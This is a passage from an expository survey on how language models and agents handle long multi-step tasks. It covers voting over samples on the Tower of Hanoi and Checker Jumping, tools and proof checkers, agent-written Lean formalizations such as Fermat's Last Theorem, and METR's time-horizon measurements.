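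Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated errors by having gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice. It got none of them wrong both times. This rules out widespread strong correlation between errors, but the sample covered only about 1% of the puzzle and could easily have missed a few moves that the model repeatedly gets wrong.

Some errors in the full run were correlated. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. With long replies allowed, this happened much more often, especially when the program repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Red-flagging removed some of these double errors, which the researchers consider more important than its small effect on average accuracy.

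Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The position was:

- first peg: [20, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 12, 1]
- second peg: [13]
- third peg: [14, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2]

Disk 1 had just moved, so the right move was to put disk 2 from the third peg onto disk 13. In many replies, the model read the third list from the wrong end, mistook 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. It wrote the 13 at the start of the list in some of these replies and at the end in others, so the program counted the same mistake as two different answers.

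That split probably helped. With three answers and 18 votes, a lead of exactly three over the runner-up means the winner had 8, 9 or 10 votes, so the wrong move also had between 8 and 10. If the wrong replies had all written the new position the same way, the vote would have been close to a coin toss. Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples afterwards, and the right answer's lead over each of the two wrong answers kept growing. Even so, a model that was right on 99.8% of moves overall was right only about half the time on this one, and the researchers don't explain why this position was so much harder.

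Voting over repeated samples compares a model's answers only with each other. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper that treats MAKER as an example of decomposition with cross-checking, describes the voting as random redundancy, in contrast to a check that logically excludes wrong answers.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a limit on what redundancy can do. When solvers share causes of error, the chance of a wrong majority approaches, as votes are added, the chance that those causes push accuracy below one half. Correlation that leaves accuracy above one half only means that more votes are needed. If each step had only a one-in-a-million chance of being one where most replies agree on a wrong answer, a run as long as MAKER's would succeed at most 35% of the time, even with unlimited votes.

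Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the replies do not all respond to the same text. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that with an error correlation of 0.3, eight attempts at a competition mathematics problem are worth only 2.6 independent votes. Giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not solve the problem of correlated errors.

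### Failure on a shorter puzzle

Checker Jumping needs far fewer moves than the 20-disk tower, yet the same kind of voting fails on it. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a complete strategy for the puzzle, used one call per move and applied MAKER's rule with a margin of three, but without red-flagging. Voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76% with 11 checkers of each colour, but stopped working beyond that size. The last column shows their proposed repair.

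| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

The difference lies in how errors are distributed across moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's estimated error rate did not exceed 8% on any move. On Checker Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Other models failed on largely different moves, so combining votes from several models might help, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

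On the hardest moves, o4-mini usually identified the right checker to move but copied the board incorrectly, leaving one red checker out of a long row. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. The small transformers of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had the same trouble with strings made of only two symbols. Tower of Hanoi positions are easier to copy because each disk has a different number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares but leave this for later work.

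They also doubt that red-flagging would catch systematic errors in which the model is confident. It might catch these particular errors, because a board with a missing checker has the wrong length, and a format check like MAKER's, which makes sure that no disk is missing, would reject it. If all the wrong replies to a move had the wrong length, only correct votes would remain, even on a move that the model got wrong 60% of the time. The failure is therefore strong evidence against voting alone but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole. Such a check would not help with move 10,241, where the wrong replies listed all the disks.

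LEAD gives the model a little more context when votes disagree. For each move, it first samples single moves, usually as many as there are checkers of each colour, and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, it samples runs of eight moves, some starting at the current position and others one move earlier. It discards any run that contradicts the move already made and chooses the next move by vote among the rest.

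A model can be more accurate on a hard move if it starts from an earlier position. On its worst move with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The error therefore depended on the starting text, not on the move itself. When Pushkin and Abbé removed the votes from earlier starting points, o4-mini's success rate with 12 checkers of each colour dropped from 56% to 4%.

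This works against the advice to make every subtask as small as possible. Without voting, GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could make any number of moves per call than when it was limited to one. With 17 checkers of each colour, all 17 one-move samples often agreed on a wrong answer, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of samples to 70 per move. LEAD then solved 80% of these puzzles, using about 43.5 million tokens for each 323-move solution, compared with about 2.1 million for plain voting.

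Whether to use extra computation for more votes or longer thinking depends on the errors each would leave. In a model from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a large enough vote is more accurate than one longer answer using the same computation when the rate of errors shared across samples is lower than the rate of errors left after long thinking.

A small reimplementation also ran into systematic errors. In *maker-rs* (2026), the programmer Robert Allen (account name zircote) reports that gpt-5-mini failed at the second move of the Tower of Hanoi with a plain prompt, because most of its replies were wrong in the same way. After Allen added worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the system completed the 31 moves for five disks without an error, at about 2.7 calls per move. Per-step accuracy was then about 95%, so without voting it would have had only a 20% chance of finishing.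 The test supports the basic method, but 31 moves are too few to reveal problems that occur once in thousands. No other group seems to have published a run of a million moves.

### Letting the model choose the split

In an appendix, Meyerson and colleagues describe preliminary experiments on multiplication in which the model itself decides how to divide the work. One call proposes two simpler subproblems and a way to combine their answers. Other calls split those subproblems again, down to a fixed depth of five, which allows up to 32 subproblems at the lowest level. Further calls solve these and combine the results. All the calls use gpt-4.1-mini.

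The vote works differently here because two good ways of splitting a problem rarely match word for word. For each decision, the system generates 2k − 1 candidates, then uses separate model calls to vote on them until one has k votes. Exact matching is also a problem on many practical tasks. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples raised scores on a set of Python programming problems by only 2 percentage points, since correct programs can differ in their text. Voting on a list of candidates avoids the need for exact matches, but the votes come from the same model that generated the candidates, so they could miss the same errors.

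As k increased, the system's solve rate rose to 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% on products of two six-digit numbers, both higher than the rates for a single call. Meyerson and colleagues contrast this with the failed multiplication networks of Bai and colleagues, but those networks had to answer in one pass without written steps, so the comparison provides little evidence about voting.

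The experiment goes further than the Tower of Hanoi because the model writes the plan, so voting has to filter out bad plans as well as bad arithmetic. Multiplication is an easy case, however, because school textbooks explain how to break up a product, and gpt-4.1-mini's training data surely included many such explanations. GPT-5.2 did much worse when it chose its own way to split less familiar problems in mathematics and computer science. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no split into steps that a model usually gets right, or have one that is too hard to find.

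## Code execution, machine checking and long real tasks

Voting removes a mistake only if most of the model's other answers avoid it. Ordinary software doesn't share the model's mistakes, so it can also help by carrying out steps the model has planned or checking steps the model has written.

### Programs and solvers

Language models often split a problem correctly and then get the arithmetic wrong, as Gao, Madaan and colleagues observed in *PAL* (2022). They therefore had the model write its reasoning as a program and ran it in a Python interpreter. If a shop buys 23 boxes of 48 pencils and sells 517 pencils, the model writes "left = 23 * 48 - 517" and the interpreter returns 587. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, OpenAI's Codex scored 15 percentage points higher with this method than Google's much larger PaLM-540B did with chain of thought. The gap does not measure the effect of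 the interpreter alone, because the models also differed and OpenAI had trained Codex on code.

The survey *Advancing Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists symbolic solvers alongside Python as tools for the same purpose. For a logic puzzle, the model translates each clue into a formal constraint, and the solver searches for a table that satisfies all of them. The solver handles the backtracking, which GPT-4o and other ordinary models did badly on large puzzles.

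The model can still mistranslate a clue for the solver. Suppose Arnold, Beth and Carla live in a row of three houses, with Beth in the middle and Arnold to her left. The only solution is Arnold, Beth, Carla. If the model puts Beth in the first house, the solver finds no solution, which reveals the mistake. If the model confuses left and right, the solver returns Carla, Beth, Arnold. That order is wrong, but it satisfies the mistranslated constraints, so the solver doesn't detect the error.

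### Twelve models with and without a solver

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how much an exact tool helps with tasks that require tracking a changing state. In the main task, PermutationProbe, the model must turn a shuffled list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target list by swapping neighbouring items. For example, it can turn [C, A, B] into [A, B, C] by swapping C with A and then C with B. A puzzle's depth, which ranges from 1 to 60, is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. A program applied the model's swaps to the starting list and checked whether the result matched the target.

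The table shows accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps for five of the 12 models. The last column gives the depth at which accuracy without the solver fell to one half.

| Model | Reasoning alone | Told the number of swaps | With the solver | Depth at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 20.8% | 76.1% | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6% | 29.8% | 85.2% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 89.7% | 22 |
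| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 93.6% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 93.1% | 29 |

Across all 12 models, accuracy on these deeper puzzles was 17 to 42% without the solver and 76 to 94% with it. Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

The models were given a ready-made solver, so the experiment does not test whether they can write the program themselves, as Gao and colleagues' method requires. They only had to pass the puzzle to the solver and report its answer, but they still failed 6 to 24% of the time because of formatting, reading or copying mistakes. Writing a program would not have been hard here, because repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order gives a shortest solution.

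Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an exact solver shows the most that a tool could add. This matters especially for their results on realistic tasks. On bug-finding problems from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software issues, GPT-4o improved from 24.1% to 86.4%, but programmers have no exact solver for finding bugs. (Wu works for two AI companies that may have an interest in such tools, though neither funded the research.)

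### Is there a limit at 19 to 31 steps?

For the main set of models, accuracy without the solver fell to one half at depths between 19 and 31. Guo and colleagues call this depth the deterministic horizon and attribute it to the transformer architecture. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and less than 10% beyond depth 50. They describe the decline with an error rate that rises at each step i:

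ε(i) = ε₀ + γ·i / L.

For GPT-4o, ε₀ is 0.02 and γ/L is 0.001, so the chance of an error rises from 2.1% at the first step to 4.2% at the 22nd. Summing these rates over d steps gives a chance of about exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²) that the run contains no error. This chance falls to 50% at about 22 steps and 10% at 50. With a constant error rate that also gave 50% at 22 steps, it would still be 21% at 50. By the same formula, the success rate falls to 95% after only about 2.4 steps.

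The proposed cause is that attention spreads over more tokens as the chain of thought grows, which makes the current state harder to read. In five open models, attention did spread out more with each step, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to the important tokens, which they did not measure separately.

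Longer lists may also contribute. A list of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps, so every puzzle deeper than that has 12 or 16 items. In those puzzles, the model has more to copy at each step as well as more steps to complete.

The claim of an architectural ceiling depends largely on one finetuning experiment. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 shortest solutions, and its accuracy on deep puzzles rose by only 0.9 points. But in earlier experiments with small transformers, scratchpads that failed in one format worked in another. One failure with a small model and a modest training set is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. Guo and colleagues agree that larger models and datasets are needed to separate the limits of the architecture from those of the training data.

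Results on other tasks show that 19 to 31 steps is not a general limit for transformers. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to one half at 29 swaps here, but Raju and Netrapalli found that it solved the list problem more than half the time with about 50 numbers. GPT-5 added up more than 2,000 looked-up numbers with 80% accuracy. Each step in those tasks changes a single number, whereas each swap changes a list of up to 16 items whose order the model has to track. The reasoning models also ran at medium effort, so Guo and colleagues treat the models' horizons as lower bounds.

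The solver gave better results at every depth measured. The horizon therefore marks only where accuracy without a tool falls below a chosen level, not where a tool starts to help.

### Whether the transformer or the tool composes

People disagree about whether a tool repairs a transformer's failure to compose steps. Some argue that it does, because the model still has to find the decomposition. Gao and colleagues describe turning the problem into runnable steps as the only task left for the model to learn. A correct program for the list problem works at every length, so it expresses the general rule that GPT-3 failed to learn from lists of up to five numbers. On this view, the model's use of an interpreter matters no more than an engineer's use of a calculator.

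The opposing view is that the tool does the composing. Guo and colleagues call confusing the prediction of an algorithm's execution text with running the algorithm the "Simulator Fallacy." They recommend that the model choose the tool and interpret its output, while the tool tracks the state.

The first view is enough for building a reliable system whenever a short program can solve the task. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is as short for twenty disks as for eight, so the model does not have to write more as the puzzle grows. In a large software project or a long mathematical proof, though, the model does have to write more as the task grows. Thousands of parts have to fit together, and no interpreter can determine what they should be.

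### How a checker changes the error arithmetic

Suppose that a model proposes a correct step with probability p, and that a sound and complete checker accepts every correct step and rejects every wrong one. A rejected step costs another attempt but never becomes the input to a later step. If attempts are independent, each step takes 1/p attempts on average, and s steps take s/p. If the system may try each step up to r times, the chance of completing all of them is

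(1 − (1 − p)^r)^s.

With p = 0.4 and a million steps, a limit of 37 attempts per step gives a success rate above 99% for the whole task, and each step takes 2.5 attempts on average. The table compares the checker with a vote that needs a margin of three, assuming all the wrong answers agree.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Vote picks the right step | Average attempts with a checker |
|---|---|---|
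| 90% | 99.9% | 1.1 |
| 40% | 23% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 100 |

This depends on the checker being sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong step. If it accepts one in every thousand wrong steps, then with p = 0.4 about 0.15% of accepted steps are wrong, and a run of 1,000 steps has a 22% chance of having no errors.

Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, comes close to this ideal. A small part of its software, the kernel, checks every inference. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect another. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* demonstrated such a bug, which made Lean mark a very short, bogus proof as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to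 4.33.1 and is fixed in version 4.34.0-rc1.

Even a perfect checker cannot make up for a bad plan. If the plan includes a false lemma, the model cannot prove it, however many times it tries. Lean will also accept a proof of a true lemma that is of no use for the final theorem.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. A formal proof is much longer because Lean, the proof checker, needs every step, including those mathematicians consider obvious. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. An earlier formalization of a result by the mathematician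 Peter Scholze took a community of specialists about 18 months, according to *Prove2Me* (2026).

The first attempts failed, although the agents could already check their proofs with Lean. After some early progress, they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. The project succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform developed by Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, and collaborators at Columbia University.

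Prove2Me stores the proof as a graph. Each node, called a card, is one theorem, and arrows connect it to the theorems its proof uses. An agent can prove a theorem from the statements below it in the graph without seeing their proofs, and even before anyone has proved them. Agents can therefore work in parallel, and a change to one proof does not affect the others as long as the statement stays the same. Each card also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for results they could reuse.

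Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account, shows that much of the work went into getting the statements right. Before an agent worked on a statement, others usually checked whether it was true as written. On the ninth day, agents found that one was false, corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it in less than three hours. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

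These reviews relied on Claude's judgment and could be wrong, but a mistaken approval could only waste time, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false lemma. The agents' estimates of difficulty were also unreliable. One step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, and a lemma expected to take days depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months.

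Checking every card separately does not guarantee that the whole proof is valid. If the proofs of two theorems each rely on the other theorem, Lean can accept both cards even though neither theorem has been established. After the platform marked the final theorem as proved, the team therefore planned an independent check of the whole graph. It would recompile every proof, match it to its statement, and confirm that the graph had no loops and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic reports that the finished proof passed Lean and uses only those axioms. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved Fermat's Last Theorem as stated in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

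The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs. The agents generated about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem, including failed attempts and messages between agents. The reliability that a checker brings to a long task therefore comes partly from using more computation.

People wrote the one-line statement of the goal in Lean and occasionally set priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon, but they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics during the run. The overall plan came from earlier mathematicians. The agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and took the opening reduction from a project at Imperial College London. They adapted 106 files from that project and one other. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial project, told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says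 Claude did it*) that people can learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

This is much stronger evidence for decomposition than the million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, because the agents had to invent thousands of intermediate statements themselves. It still only partly tests the factored cognition hypothesis, because the agents started from a known proof and nothing limited each of them to a small amount of context.

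### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the published proof that their list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a Lean version, which the company's *Notes from the frontier* describes as the longest proof in the history of mathematics. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, finished it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

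Mathematicians had disagreed about whether AI could do this. In a Lean community (2024) discussion, one participant predicted that AI might soon manage it because the arguments are long but fairly elementary, while Fermat's Last Theorem needs much more advanced machinery. *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (Testa, 2026) argued in March 2026 that existing AI-written proofs were too verbose and hard to maintain to scale to the classification. That prediction failed within eight months. Testa also argued that AI provers depend on human-built libraries, a prepared outline and constant supervision. This fits the Fermat project better, although the supervision there was light.

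Another large project was Axiom's formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry with about 7,654 pages. By Axiom's account, which Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company imposed a loose hierarchy and let agents find tasks that they could do in parallel. At first, one of its Lean experts taught the agents what good definitions and proofs look like. Carina Hong, the chief executive, said that one difficulty was keeping definitions consistent across some 16 million lines. A proof checker does not solve this, because two definitions of the same concept can each be valid and still not fit together.

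In both formalizations, people had already worked out the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 had no published proof to follow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude's help and presented it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean reported that the proof had passed its checker. A checker can therefore support the search for a new decomposition as well as the execution of a known one, although this example does not show how much of the plan came from Claude and how much from Alpöge.

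### Time horizons on software tasks

Most real tasks have neither a ready-made solver nor a checker for every step. METR tests agents on such tasks, mainly in software and research engineering, and estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human needs to do it, before a model's success rate falls to 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's study, reports that METR paid people to attempt the tasks and offered bonuses for speed or success. METR took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, leaving out people who gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit. The table combines figures from this review with newer ones from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

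| Model | Human time for tasks completed half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes |
| o3 | Nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | About 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours |

METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months. After METR added longer tasks and removed faulty ones in January 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimated recent growth at about tenfold per year, or a doubling in less than four months.

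The highest figures are uncertain because the test has too few tasks that are hard for the latest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that even the expanded set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and later corrected this to 12. In Poleg's chart of METR's data in *The Task Horizon*, the most recent top result dates from April 2026, so these figures do not describe the best models of late 2026.

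### A constant risk of failure, and its revision

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fits METR's data reasonably well. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life, and for constant per-step accuracy, with minutes in place of steps. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* justifies the formula by treating a task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt.

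Ord changed this view in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton tested the assumption. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter k:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The risk of failure per minute is constant when k = 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for every model was significantly below 1. For people, k was about 0.37. The table shows the effect on a model with a 12-hour horizon.

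| Required success rate | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 10% | 40 hours | 89 hours |

The model is therefore less reliable on short tasks, and more reliable on very long ones, than it would be if its risk of failure were constant. But METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that the 99% horizon, which matters for much practical work, is very uncertain.

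A falling risk need not contradict the puzzle and running-sum experiments, where errors became more likely as a run went on, because METR's data compare success on different tasks and do not record when an agent makes its first mistake. As in the averages of Panda and colleagues, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk appear to fall even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose the half-life is one hour for the hard half of the tasks and 100 hours for the easy half. Average success then falls from 100% to 75% as task length increases from zero to one hour, but only from 47% to 44% between 10 and 20 hours, because the model already fails almost all the hard tasks at those lengths. The risk could also fall because agents recover from their mistakes, for example by running tests.

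*On Economics of A S I Agents*, a forum post, argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the highest risk of failure. With k = 0.6, a task that one agent completes half the time would succeed 40% of the time if two agents each did half of it, and 18% if ten agents each did a tenth. This holds only if the risk falls during a run. If k is below 1 just because tasks differ in difficulty, a new agent faces no higher risk than one that continues. The calculation also omits checks between the pieces. If a reliable test can reject a failed piece, the system can repeat that piece alone, as the agents did with individual theorems in the Fermat project.

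### What task length leaves out

METR's results show that models with tools can complete work that takes people many hours. Such work normally contains far more than 31 dependent steps, so the horizon Guo and colleagues measured without tools doesn't apply to agents that can run code and test their results.

The results are much weaker evidence of how well the transformer composes steps. Two tasks that each take a person four hours can have very different computation graphs. One might require a single difficult idea, and the other hundreds of routine edits that each depend on the last. Longer tasks may also be less familiar, have vaguer instructions or need more specialised knowledge, and any of these could lower the success rate even if errors don't accumulate. But an agent that finds a suitable software library can skip much of the work that took a person hours.

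The eight-hour time limit for people adds a bias, because if only the fastest people finish a hard task, their average time understates how long most people would need. Since METR scores the finished result, a success could come from a flawless run or from one with many corrected mistakes.

Researchers could test composition better by giving agents software tasks built from the same kinds of change and varying only how many of the changes depend on one another. They could run each task with and without code execution and record every mistake, including those the agent later fixed. This would show whether failures grow with reasoning depth or with the difficulty of individual steps, and how much of the recovery comes from running tests.
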